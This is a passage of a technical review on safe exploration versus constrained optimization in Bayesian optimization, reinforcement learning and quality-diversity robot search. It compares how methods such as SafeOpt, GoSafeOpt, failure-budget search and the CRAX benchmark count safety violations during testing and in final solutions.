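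The theorem applies to payoffs that are either 0 or 1. Suppose a strategy keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times some function φ(n), whatever the success rates of the options. Then for any three or more options with different success rates, all below 1, there is some ordering of the options for which

E[rₙ] ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·φ(n)).

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other, and D is a constant that depends on the success rates. The lower bound grows as φ(n) shrinks, so the more tightly a strategy controls its losses during testing, the larger its final error must be. The theorem refers to "some ordering" because a strategy that always recommends the first option is right whenever the best option comes first.

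The proof concerns the case where the best option has an unlucky start. An option that succeeds 60% of the time will fail five tests in a row about 1% of the time. A strategy that avoids losses then has little reason to test that option again, so the mistake may never be corrected. If the strategy tested the option 50 times regardless of the results, the chance of seeing only failures would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

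The two approaches improve at very different rates. Suppose three options succeed 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. If a program tests them equally often and recommends the one with the best average, doubling the tests from 300 to 600 divides Bubeck and colleagues' upper bound on the simple regret by about 55, and each later doubling divides it by more. UCB, a standard strategy for keeping cumulative regret low, tests each inferior option only about log n times in n tests. If the program uses UCB with a typical setting and recommends the most-tested option, doubling the tests eventually divides the corresponding bound by only about four.

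This trade-off is weaker than it may appear. Bubeck and colleagues stress that the theorem matters for large n, and that for moderate n a strategy with low cumulative regret can also make the better recommendation. Low losses in testing never rule out a good result, because if a program recommends each option with a probability equal to its share of the tests, its expected simple regret is exactly its expected cumulative regret divided by n. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that the two aims call for different algorithms.

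The theorem also concerns reward, not safety limits, so it supports a trade-off between safety and quality only by analogy. The analogy is close when one number measures both performance and safety, as in the formulation of Kim and colleagues, because avoiding unsafe candidates then means avoiding poor ones. It is much looser when performance and safety are measured separately. A program has to test inferior options to be sure that they are inferior, but a program searching for safe gaits does not have to measure how fast the unsafe ones are. Avoiding unsafe gaits lowers quality only if the program mistakes safe gaits for unsafe ones, or if it has to test dangerous gaits to reach or learn about good ones.

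### Safe exploration at little extra cost

Huang, Yang and Liang prove that safe exploration can need almost no more data than unrestricted exploration. Their program starts with a baseline policy known to be safe, with a cost at least κ below the limit. At each stage, it selects from the policies whose predicted cost plus possible error is within the limit, and runs the one for which its model's predictions are most uncertain. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

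For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the best known bound for unrestricted exploration is about HS²A/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted loss of reward. If safety matters only during exploration, their bound is about

(HS²A / m²) · (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

where m is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithms. The number of episodes grows with S, A, H and 1/ε in the same way as before, which is why the paper's title can promise "nearly no additional" data. The effect of the baseline policy is also small when ε is small. With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second term in the brackets adds 1% to the first.

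However, the factor 1/m² can be large. Total cost per episode is at most 1 in the model, and with a gap of 0.1 the bound is 100 times higher than without a constraint. If a separate safety limit, also with a gap of 0.1, applies during use, the main term is 10,000 times higher. These are upper bounds, so a real program might need far fewer episodes.

The guarantee also depends on averaging cost over episodes. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the baseline policy has a cost of 0, and a risky policy always has a cost of 1. A program that follows the risky policy in 10% of its episodes and the baseline in the rest has an expected cost of 0.1, so it counts as safe. "Zero constraint violation" is therefore compatible with an accident in one episode out of ten. The proof relies on such mixtures, showing that once the program has learned enough about a safe mixture of the two policies, it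 has also learned enough about the risky policy itself. The program can therefore learn about dangerous regions by entering them in a small share of its episodes. If the limit were zero, it could not follow the risky policy at all, the gap m would be zero, and the bound would be infinite.

The results for and against a trade-off can both be correct, largely because a search can occasionally cross a dangerous gap when its safety limit applies to the average over all tests, but never when the limit applies to every test.

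SOOPER avoids the problem of cut-off regions by making a stronger assumption about its starting point. Wendl and colleagues assume that, from every state, the fallback policy's cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. As the model improves, the check before each action then becomes less likely to interrupt the best policy. They prove that, with high probability, the program stays within its expected-cost limit in every episode while its cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof also requires a model with reliable error estimates and known limits on how sharply the environment can respond to small changes.

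SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled that policy's reward, staying within the safety limit throughout five repetitions. In the simulated tasks with altered dynamics, it did at least as well as every other method that respected the limits. That comparison does not show whether a method that broke the limits could have done better.

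Other recent results also suggest that caution can slow learning only slightly if the program starts with enough knowledge of what is safe. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), which again defines safety by expected cost, gives a method that has no violation in any episode and uses its known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. A logarithm rises by only half when the number of episodes rises from 10,000 to a million. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that its safe exploration phase ends within a bounded number of steps and that the resulting policy is near-optimal. The bound grows with the number of states and the number of visits each state needs.

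Sometimes making the output safe requires extra training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* finds that if the delivered policy may slightly exceed its cost limit, a program can learn a near-optimal one in about as many episodes as it would need with no limit. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the bound on the number of episodes rises by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. With 10 steps per episode and a gap of 1, the bound is 100 times as large.

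None of these results concerns an archive. In a search for one best solution, a cut-off region matters only if it contains that solution, but in a quality-diversity search, every cell the search cannot reach is a loss. The invented search B, which screened its candidates, filled 150 cells, while search A filled 200. A strict screen could cause such a difference even if B's best elite were as fast as A's.

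### The cost of certifying an archive

Checking that an archive is safe can itself cause evaluation harm, because it requires testing the elites. Suppose a user wants 95% confidence that an elite breaks the limit in under 1% of uses. The elite then needs 299 trials without a violation, by the earlier formula for clean records.

For an archive of 200 elites, that is 59,800 trials, about six times the 10,000 evaluations of search A or B. Even if every elite is good enough, with a true violation rate of 0.5%, the trials will cause about 299 violations, compared with 10 in the whole of search B.

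An elite with a true violation rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation, so only about 45 of these 200 elites would be certified. If the user stopped testing each elite at its first violation, the expected totals would fall to about 31,000 trials and 155 violations, but about 155 acceptable elites would remain uncertified. The user could instead allow one violation in 473 trials, which gives the same confidence. But the user must choose this rule beforehand, because extending a test only after a violation would make unacceptable elites more likely to pass.

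The 95% confidence also applies to each elite separately, so if all 200 had a true rate of 1%, about ten would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about the whole archive at once, a user could require 826 clean trials per elite, or 165,200 in total.

Certifying only the expected violation rate takes far fewer trials. If users will pick elites at random, 299 trials of randomly picked elites without a violation are enough to show that this rate is below 1%. At a true rate of 0.5%, those trials would cause only one or two violations. However, an archive with 199 elites that never fail and one that always fails would pass this test 22% of the time.

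On physical robots, certification may do more harm than it prevents. If people use the archive 1,000 times at a violation rate of 0.5%, they will cause about 5 violations, but testing every elite 299 times beforehand would have caused about 300.

### Adding the two harms

Such comparisons treat a violation in testing and a violation in use as the same kind of loss. On that basis, it is possible to work out whether search A or search B does less harm overall. Assume that all violations are equally severe, that users pick elites at random, and that each use of an unsafe elite causes one violation. After u uses, each search's expected total is its violations during the search plus u times its share of unsafe elites:

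A: 400 + 0.01u

B: 10 + 0.02u.

A and B both reach 790 violations when people have used the archive 39,000 times. B does less harm if people use it less than that, and A does less if they use it more.

The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 3,900 uses if a violation in use is ten times as bad as one in testing, perhaps because bystanders are present. It rises to 78,000 if unsafe elites fail in only half of their uses. It falls to about 2,050 if users prefer fast robots and so pick an unsafe elite 20% of the time from B's archive but only 1% of the time from A's.

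The calculation also assumes that users keep using an unsafe elite after it causes a violation. If they withdrew each one after its first violation, A would cause at most 402 violations in total and B at most 13, so A would never catch up. The figure of 39,000 is more realistic when many people have copies of the archive and do not share accident reports.

Adding the harms is sometimes wrong regardless of the numbers. A stripped gear and an injured person can't be added until someone decides how many gears an injury is worth. The total also doesn't show who gets hurt. In Bubeck and colleagues' medical example, the patients in the trial have the same disease as those who will benefit from the trial, and each test is also a treatment, so it makes some sense to count all their outcomes together. It makes less sense if a company's tests injure people who never agreed to take part and will never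 use the product.

Later benefits cannot make up for breaking a strict limit. If the safety budget allows no injuries during testing, a search that injures a patient has failed, even if using its archive later prevents many more injuries.

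## Why safe-exploration and constrained-optimization papers report different numbers

Researchers in constrained optimization and safe exploration would rank searches A and B in opposite orders. Constrained-optimization researchers report on what a search returns, so they would favour A, which has the safer archive. B had far fewer violations, so safe-exploration researchers would favour it because they report on every test. Both rankings are correct because the two groups are solving different problems, though the problems look almost the same when written down.

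Let f be performance, s the safety function and h its limit. The search tests candidates x₁, …, x_N and returns a solution x̂.

- Constrained optimization: maximize f(x̂), subject to s(x̂) ≤ h.
- Safe exploration: maximize f(x̂), subject to s(x̂) ≤ h and s(xᵢ) ≤ h for every test i.

The first statement does not constrain the tests, so a search can solve it perfectly and still break the limit in every test but one.

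### Bayesian optimization that allows unsafe tests

Both groups use Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for problems in which each test is slow or expensive. After every test, the program updates a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts each untested candidate's score, with a margin of uncertainty. A formula called the acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next candidate. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) divides constrained Bayesian optimization into methods that look for a safe solution but allow unsafe tests, and methods that guarantee safety throughout the search.

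Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, describe a method of the first kind. In their example, a food company wants a cookie with as few calories as possible that at least 95% of tasters still like. The company can find out which recipes people like only by holding taste tests. Its problem is to

minimize E[f(x)], subject to Pr(Cₖ(x)) ≥ 1 − δₖ for every k,

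where f(x) is now the number of calories in recipe x, Cₖ(x) means that the recipe satisfies constraint k, and δₖ is the chance of error that the company accepts. The constraints have to hold only for the recipe that the company finally chooses.

The program picks each test by maximizing

a(x) = EI(x) · Pr(C₁(x)) · Pr(C₂(x)) · …

Here EI(x), the expected improvement, is the average amount by which x would beat the best acceptable candidate so far, counting a worse result as zero. If there is no acceptable candidate yet, the program ignores EI and tests whatever is most likely to satisfy the constraints. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) traces the formula to work by Schonlau and colleagues in 1998. Other researchers later repeated that work independently. *Efficient Multi-Objective Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Bridge Girder* (2025)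 calls the formula popular.

This formula lowers a risky candidate's score but does not rule the candidate out. Suppose gait P would raise the best speed by 0.01 metres per second on average and has a 95% chance of staying within the motor's limit. Gait Q would raise it by 0.10 on average but has only a 20% chance of staying within the limit. P scores 0.0095 and Q scores 0.02, so the program tests Q, even though Q will probably overload the motor.

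*Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (Gardner, Kusner and colleagues, 2014) points out that a failed test is useful in this kind of search because it helps the model learn where the permitted region lies. In one of the paper's simulations, the method broke the limit in 14 of its 30 tests. Those tests lay close to the best permitted solution or around a better one that the constraint ruled out. Random testing broke the limit 22 times and missed the best solution.

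On real data, the method that found better settings often had more violations too. Gardner and colleagues tuned a program that finds similar items in a data set quickly by accepting approximate answers. They wanted it to run as fast as possible without making more classification errors than an exact search. They gave each method 100 tests per data set and averaged the results over ten runs. On a data set about insurance customers, their method found settings 18.6 times as fast as the exact search, and 84% of its tests broke the error limit. Random testing found settings 9.7 times as fast, and 74% of its tests broke the limit. Their method found faster settings than random testing on all eight data sets and had more violations on six. They attribute this to the fastest settings often being right at the limit, so the method has to test on both sides of it.

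None of this did any harm, because these were feasibility constraints, and breaking one only meant that a computer misclassified a few more items. Gelbart and colleagues say that known dangerous limits should be given to the program in advance. For example, chemists may know that certain combinations of reagents explode, and nobody wants to find that boundary "by trial and error explosions of our laboratory". Their method can use such a rule, but it does not protect against a danger that nobody has written down.

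### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for dangers of that kind. One of its steps applies the earlier condition for certifying untested candidates, l(z) − L · d(z, x) ≥ h. SafeOpt uses a single function f for both performance and safety, and a candidate is safe if f(x) ≥ h. The user supplies a finite list of candidates, the threshold h, at least one seed known to be safe, and L, the fastest rate at which f can change with distance. Each round has five steps.

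1. For every candidate, the program computes the interval μ(x) ± √β · σ(x), where μ is the model's prediction, σ is its uncertainty and β sets the level of caution. It keeps only the part that overlaps with the candidate's earlier intervals, so an interval can never widen. Let l(x) and u(x) be its lower and upper ends.
2. It adds a new candidate x′ to the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
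3. It marks the safe candidates that could be the best, meaning those whose u(x) is at least as high as the largest l in the safe set.
4. It marks the safe candidates that could enlarge the safe set. These are the ones that would certify a new candidate if their true value were as high as u(x).
5. It tests the marked candidate with the widest interval and updates the model.

Suppose h is 10 and L is 2. Candidates P, Q and R are in the safe set, and candidate S is not.

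| Safe candidate | Interval | Distance to S | Could be the best? | Could certify S? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 to 16 | 5 | Yes | No, since 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Q | 12 to 18 | 3.5 | Yes | Yes, since 18 − 7 = 11 |
| R | 10.5 to 13 | 1 | No | Yes, since 13 − 2 = 11 |

SafeOpt tests Q, which has the widest interval. If the result narrows Q's interval to between 17 and 18, S becomes safe to test, because 17 − 7 = 10. The constraint-weighted formula could have selected S immediately if S looked promising enough.

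Sui and colleagues prove that, with joint probability at least 1 − δ, every tested candidate satisfies f(xₜ) ≥ h and, after enough rounds, the recommended candidate is within ε of the best one that a safe search could reach from the seeds if it learned f to within ε. Halving ε multiplies the number of rounds in their bound by at least four.

The proof assumes that the seeds are safe, that L is correct, that the noise is bounded and averages out, and that f is smooth in a sense that depends on the Gaussian process, with a known bound B on its complexity. It also needs very wide intervals, with

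β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ),

where t is the round and γ measures how much t tests could reveal about f. Even if γ were only 1, √β at round 100 would be about 363 for δ = 0.05, so each interval would extend 363 standard deviations either side of the prediction. A search with intervals that wide would certify very little in 100 tests. Anyone who uses narrower ones gets a faster search without the theorem's protection.

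As Sui and colleagues suggest, users who do not know L can drop it and certify a candidate whenever the lower end of its own interval is above h. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also relies directly on the model's predictions, on the grounds that most existing methods depend on an extra critical setting and a discrete list of candidates.

A 95% guarantee means different things in constrained optimization and safe exploration. For Gelbart and colleagues, δ = 0.05 means that the model gives at least a 95% probability that the chosen solution satisfies a constraint. For Sui and colleagues, it means that at least 95% of runs contain no unsafe test. If each test in a 100-test run had a 95% chance of being safe, the run would have about five violations on average.

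SafeOpt's guarantee also covers the true value f(x), not the noisy reading. If a candidate's true value is exactly at the threshold, half its readings will fall below the threshold. Kim and colleagues, who define safety by the reading, would count each of those readings as a violation, while Sui and colleagues would count none.

Performance figures also differ because safe-exploration papers may compare a search only with the best solution it could safely reach. Suppose the best gait a search can safely reach from its seeds walks at 0.30 metres per second, and the best safe gait anywhere walks at 0.40. A search that returns the first gait has no shortfall by Sui and colleagues' measure, but a shortfall of 0.10 by the usual measure in constrained optimization. In their simulations, GP-UCB, an ordinary method that ignores safety, had a negative shortfall because it found better solutions outside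 the reachable region, though some of its tests were unsafe.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings, counting a recommendation as a violation if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. For one user, GP-UCB's fourth suggestion was a violation, while SafeOpt's first four were all safe. Over the whole test, SafeOpt still made unsafe recommendations, though very rarely, which can happen because real data may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

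Sukhija and colleagues' GoSafeOpt can reach safe regions that SafeOpt cannot. It sometimes tests a policy that it has not certified, monitors the robot's state, and switches to a backup policy before the robot breaks a limit. The test then counts as safe even if the policy alone would have broken the limit. The guarantee requires a bound on how far the robot can move between measurements. It also applies only to limits on the worst moment of a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, because a cost that builds up over the run could still exceed its limit after the switch.

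### Searches with a few failures to spend

Between these two problems lies a search that may fail a limited number of times. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, write it as

minimize f(x), subject to gⱼ(x) ≤ 0 for every j, and Σ Γ(xₜ) ≤ B.

Γ(xₜ) is 1 if test t breaks any limit and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all T tests. If B is zero, the problem is safe exploration. If B equals T, the last condition has no effect, and the problem is constrained optimization.

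One example is an industrial drill. Trying a few bad settings may break some drill bits, but the search may also find a way to drill faster. If a limited number of failures is allowed, SafeOpt would leave them unused because it never takes a risk. The constraint-weighted formula could use them up early because it does not account for how many are left.

Marco and colleagues' program adjusts its caution after each test. Let ρ be the current level of caution. While ρ is above 0.5, the program tests only candidates with at least a probability ρ of being safe. At or below 0.5, it uses a constraint-weighted formula like that of Gelbart and colleagues, which lets it jump to unexplored regions. It also uses that formula until it has found a first safe area, so it needs no safe seeds. The update is

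z ← z + (z_safe − z) · Γ/ΔB + (z_risk − z) · ΔB/(2ΔT),

where z is ρ converted to the scale of a standard normal distribution, z_safe and z_risk correspond to ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, and ΔB and ΔT are the failures and tests that remain. The middle term raises caution after a failure, and raises it more when few failures remain. The last term slowly lowers it again.

Suppose the level of caution, ρ, starts at 0.10, with a budget of 10 failures in 100 tests. If the first test fails, ρ rises only to 0.18, and the program continues to take risks. If ρ were again 0.10 but a failure left only one more in the budget with 50 tests to go, ρ would jump to 0.99.

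Unlike the stopping rule of Kim and colleagues, this program uses the safety budget to choose what to test. It can exceed the budget, though, because after the budget is used up it still tests candidates with an estimated safety probability of at least 99%. If 50 further tests each had an independent 99% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one more failure would be about 40%.

On a standard six-dimensional test function, with 10 failures and 100 tests allowed, the new program's average shortfall was 0.09, compared with 0.33 for the constraint-weighted formula and 0.14 for a method based on information theory. Marco and colleagues stopped the other two methods when they had used up their failures. The reported "percentage of safe evaluations" was 90% for the new program and 68% and 61% for the others. This percentage is the number of safe tests divided by the 100 allowed, so a run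 that stops early gets a low percentage even if most of its tests were safe.

### Which policy has to be safe

In reinforcement learning, the standard problem is the constrained Markov decision process:

maximize V^π(s), subject to C^π(s) ≤ d, with C^π(s) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ].

V^π(s) is the expected reward of policy π from starting state s, cₜ is the cost at step t, d is the limit, and γ again gives later costs less weight. This is a constrained-optimization problem because only the chosen policy has to be safe, not the others that the program tries on the way. A guarantee can apply to every policy the program tries, to their average, or to the last one.

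Suppose a program goes through 1,000 policies with a cost limit of 25. The expected cost is 75 for each of the first 200 policies and 12.5 for each of the other 800. The average is 25, so the program meets the limit on average, and the last policy's cost is half the limit, even though one policy in five has three times the permitted cost.

A bound on the signed total of the excesses, like the one Efroni and colleagues proved for Lagrangian methods, guarantees only the average, so policies below the limit can offset policies above it. The guarantee applies to a product only if the program keeps all its policies and picks one at random before each episode. In the example, a user of that product would get a policy that exceeds the limit in a fifth of episodes. Both the training and the product can therefore be unsafe even when the guarantee holds.

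A safety guarantee for the final policy protects the user but does not cover training. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) notes that Lagrangian methods become safe only in the long run, with no guarantee for each training step. The paper also reports training two standard methods in Safety Gym with a cost limit of zero, and both still had violations after their policies had settled. Lowering the limit to −1 eliminated one method's violations but greatly reduced its reward, and it did not help the other method.

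AutoCost searches for an extra cost function that makes the trained policy safer. It starts with 50 random cost functions, trains two agents with each, and keeps the 10% whose converged policies violate the original limit least. It then randomly alters these to make the next generation. The resulting policies had no violations in any of the test environments, which is what "zero-violation" means in the paper's title. The first generation alone needed 100 training runs, and the claim does not cover violations during those runs.

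Some reinforcement-learning methods add a safeguard that checks every action, much as SafeOpt checks every candidate, and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones before the robot carries them out. He et al. object that these methods usually need a model of how the robot moves or other prior knowledge, which they consider unrealistic in practice.

### Final policies and training violations in CRAX

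In the *CRAX* benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured both the final policies and the violations during training. They compared seven safe reinforcement-learning methods with PPO, a standard method that ignores violations. The eight simulated robot tasks included reaching goals without entering hazard zones, walking below a speed limit, and crouching under a low ceiling. Each task had three levels of difficulty. Every run lasted 500 million steps, and they repeated each one with ten random seeds.

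In the main results, a final policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25. A method won a task if its final policy had the highest reward among the safe ones.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Safe final policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Gives it a weight that rises after violations | 2 | 96% |
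| PPOPID | Adjusts that weight with a rule from control engineering | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Tells the policy how much of its cost allowance is left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Adds a penalty that grows while cost is above the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts how far each update can change the policy | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

P3O won most often, and PPOLag was safe most often. A small difference in cost could decide the winner. On the easiest level of the goal-reaching task, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 disqualified it, so PPOLag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

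A final cost 0.1 above the limit therefore counts against a method, but the table ignores everything that happened in training. In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues measure that as well. Their cumulative violation is

CumViol(π) = 1 / (d(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(Ĉ(t) − d, 0) dt.

Ĉ(t) is the measured cost per episode after t steps, and the integral covers training from T₀ to T₁. The result is the average excess during training as a fraction of the limit. If the 1,000 policies in the earlier example each ran for the same number of steps, the program would exceed its limit by 50 for a fifth of training, giving an average excess of 10 and a cumulative violation of 0.4. Unlike Ray and colleagues' cost rate, this measure does not let periods of low cost offset periods of high cost, although averaging over episodes can still hide a rare disaster.

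The appendix covers only PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS, on the easiest level. P3O had the highest cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks. Tomilin and colleagues report seven, but on two of those no method ever exceeded the limit, so they all tied at zero.

The differences were striking on the task that required a humanoid robot to walk below a speed limit.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost | Exceeded the limit in training? |
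|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPOPID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, by more than 25 on average |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four final policies are safe, so the main results don't show that three of the methods broke the limit during training. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit but barely learned to walk. An episode on this task lasts at most 2,000 steps, so a run has at least 250,000 episodes, and P3O's total excess was more than 6 million units of cost. CRPO and PPOSauté, which the appendix leaves out, finished above the limit on this task, with costs of 29 and about 480.

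The results only partly support the idea that P3O wins because it takes more risks in training. In its favor, P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks. But six of its eight wins came on the harder levels, for which Tomilin and colleagues do not report cumulative violation. On the easiest level, P3O and PPOLag won two tasks each, and one of P3O's wins was on a task where no method exceeded the limit. On the humanoid task, P3O had the most violations but earned less than either Lagrangian method.

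The two measures sometimes agree. PPOPID had less cumulative violation than PPOLag on every task where either broke the limit. On the same level, all eight of PPOPID's final policies were safe, compared with seven of PPOLag's.

The block-pushing and circular-motion tasks were the only ones on which all four methods had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the program first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe. SafeOpt avoids this by starting with safe seeds and a limit on how fast f can change. The methods in the benchmark start without such knowledge, so they learn what is unsafe by committing violations.

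### Whether violations in a simulator matter

If a developer trains a policy entirely in a simulator, freezes it and then deploys it, violations during training can't hurt anyone or damage a robot. Only the final policy can, so by this argument the main results in CRAX measure the right thing. The simulator also makes such a large comparison practical. Tomilin and colleagues needed two weeks on one graphics processor and estimate that the same runs would have taken close to a year in an older simulator.

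But researchers also use simulators to choose methods to try elsewhere, and some of those trials involve learning on real machines. Sukhija and colleagues tuned a controller by experimenting on a physical robot arm with seven joints. They argue that modern machines are often too complicated to model well, and that a single failure can cause expensive damage. An engineer who chose P3O for such a project because it had the most wins could not tell from the main results how safe it was during training.

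However, the training curves in CRAX are only a rough guide to what would happen on hardware. The simulated humanoid chooses an action every 0.015 seconds, so a real one would need about 87 days of continuous movement to complete 500 million steps. People are more likely to train in a simulator and finish on hardware, as Wendl and colleagues did with their race car. Only the violations after the switch would do harm, but cumulative violation gives them no more weight than the earlier ones in simulation.

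Tomilin and colleagues tried something similar in the simulator. They trained a policy with no cost limit for half the steps, then continued training it with a safe method for the rest. On one task, involving a robot arm, every method except FOCOPS still broke the limit after the switch. If the second half had taken place on a real arm, those violations would have been evaluation harm.

Violations in simulated training are therefore best read as an uncertain forecast of evaluation harm. The forecast matters only to developers who plan to train on a real machine, and it gives them a reason to measure violations again under conditions closer to the real ones, starting from the policy the machine will start with.

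### What "safe" means in each literature

| Type of work | What has to stay within the limit | What can still go wrong during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Bayesian optimization | The returned solution, with a chosen probability | Any number of unsafe tests |
| Failure-limited search | The returned solution and all but B of the tests | Up to B unsafe tests, and possibly more if the model is wrong or unlucky |
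| SafeOpt | The true value of every tested candidate, with a chosen probability for the whole run | Noisy readings below the threshold, and unsafe tests if an assumption fails |
| GoSafeOpt | Every moment of every test, with high probability | Trials of unsafe policies, if a backup takes over in time |
| Constrained reinforcement learning, average policy | The expected cost, averaged over all policies visited | Unsafe policies that cautious ones offset |
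| Constrained reinforcement learning, final policy | The expected cost of the last policy | Any number of unsafe policies before the last |
| Zero cumulative violation in CRAX | The average cost per episode at every point in training | Single episodes far above the limit |

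## Experiments that bear on both kinds of safety

Almost no experiment measures both how many violations a search causes and how safe its archive is to use. A few studies come closer, either by running the same search with and without a safety mechanism or by observing a search's solutions in use.

### Learning to walk inside a safe zone

Lim and colleagues ran the clearest test of safety during a quality-diversity search. Their simulated six-legged robot learns gaits in a space with dangerous areas. In an ordinary search, someone has to return the robot to its starting point after every test, but here each test starts where the last one ended. A gait that was harmless in one place can therefore take the robot into a wall in another.

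Each round goes as follows.

1. Several neural networks learn from the tests so far to predict how the robot will move.
2. The program runs a quality-diversity search inside this learned model, where nothing can break, and puts the gaits that look new or better into a buffer.
3. It predicts where each gait in the buffer would take the robot from its present position and rules out the dangerous ones.
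4. The robot executes the most useful of the remaining gaits, for instance the one least like those already in the archive. The program considers it for the archive and retrains the networks.
5. If the robot leaves the safe zone anyway, the search for new gaits pauses. From the gaits it has already tried, the robot uses the one that should do most to bring it back.

The filter in step 3 relies on a measure of how safe a position is:

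ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (D − β).

Here s is the robot's position, Ω is the danger zone, β is an optional margin, and D is the greatest distance from danger that the robot has reached so far. With no margin, ε is 1 at the safest spot and 0 at the edge. The simplest filter accepts any gait whose predicted end point has ε above zero. A stricter one looks at the direction of travel and requires

cos θ ≥ ε(s) · (1 − ε(s)),

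where θ is the angle between the predicted movement and the direction in which safety increases fastest. Suppose the safe zone is a circle with a radius of 2 metres, and the robot stands half a metre from the edge. Then ε is 0.25, and the robot may only try gaits that head within about 79 degrees of the centre. Lim and colleagues describe this rule as strictest near the edge. As printed, though, it is strictest at ε = 0.5, where it allows about 76 degrees, and it allows 90 degrees at the edge itself. Both filters use only the predicted end point, so a gait could pass even if its path crossed a danger zone on the way.

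In the main experiment, the robot had such a circle to itself. Each run lasted 10,000 evaluations, and Lim and colleagues averaged ten runs.

| Method | Resets to the start | Steps outside the safe zone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain quality-diversity search | 54 | 908 |
| Earlier model-based search, with no safety filter | 114 | 1,039.5 |
| Reset-free search | 0 | 1.0 |

If a step is one executed gait, as the length of the runs suggests, the first two methods were outside the safe zone about 9% and 10% of the time, and the reset-free search 0.01%. The comparison favours the first two, because the experimenters moved their robot back to the start whenever it was more than 50 centimetres outside the zone. Without that help, it would probably have gone further. The reset-free search averaged 1.0 steps outside per run, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so most runs probably had none and one or two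 had several.

The reset-free search also scored slightly higher than the model-based baseline on coverage and QD-score, which Lim and colleagues attribute to the preference for novel gaits in step 4. The filter did not reduce coverage, probably because no gait in this experiment is dangerous everywhere. A gait that carries the robot forward is unsafe when the robot faces the edge but safe when it faces the centre, so a rejected gait can stay in the buffer until it is safe to try. A gait that overloads a motor would do so wherever the robot stood, so a filter for motor load would have to exclude it permanently.

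For the same reason, the experiment measures safety during the search but not the safety of the archive. Coverage and QD-score don't measure safety. The chance that one use of a gait breaks the limit (pᵢ in the earlier notation) depends on the robot's position and heading, so an archive like this has no fixed share of unsafe elites. Without the filter, the robot could walk into a wall with any gait that travels far enough.

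Lim and colleagues gave the program a map of the danger zones, although they note that a robot could build one with a camera. They treated safety only as staying away from obstacles and left other dangers for later work.

They then moved the robot to a closed room, 4 metres square, with up to 15 columns. The direction filter needs a single safest direction, which a cluttered room may not have, so they used the simple filter. They also prioritised gaits that ended far from obstacles and whose outcome the networks agreed on. The reset-free search kept up with a baseline that returned to the start after every collision. A baseline without resets fell behind as the number of columns grew, because a collision makes a test invalid. These results are archive scores, reported without collision counts.

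Variety among the candidates made the search safer. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues filled the buffer with gaits that the program had optimized for a single purpose, such as making the networks disagree. The robot then needed more recovery steps and ended with a smaller archive than when random variation filled the buffer. Allmendinger and Knowles found the opposite in lethal environments, where a search that spread out lost more equipment. The difference is that Lim and colleagues' program can check a gait in its model before the robot tries it, so a varied buffer gives it more safe gaits to choose from.

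### The same method on a physical robot

In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea on a 3D-printed, four-legged robot without using a simulator. The robot tried new gaits inside a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres. In a ring 25 centimetres wide around the circle, it could use only recovery gaits. Each run lasted two hours unless the robot went beyond the ring, which ended the run.

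Smith and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing the learned model, the recovery behaviour or both. They trained each version four times.

| Version | Learned model and filter | Recovery behaviour | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | About 600 |
| No model | No | Yes | About 1,400 |
| No recovery | Yes | No | About 100 |
| MAP-Elites | No | No | About 100 |

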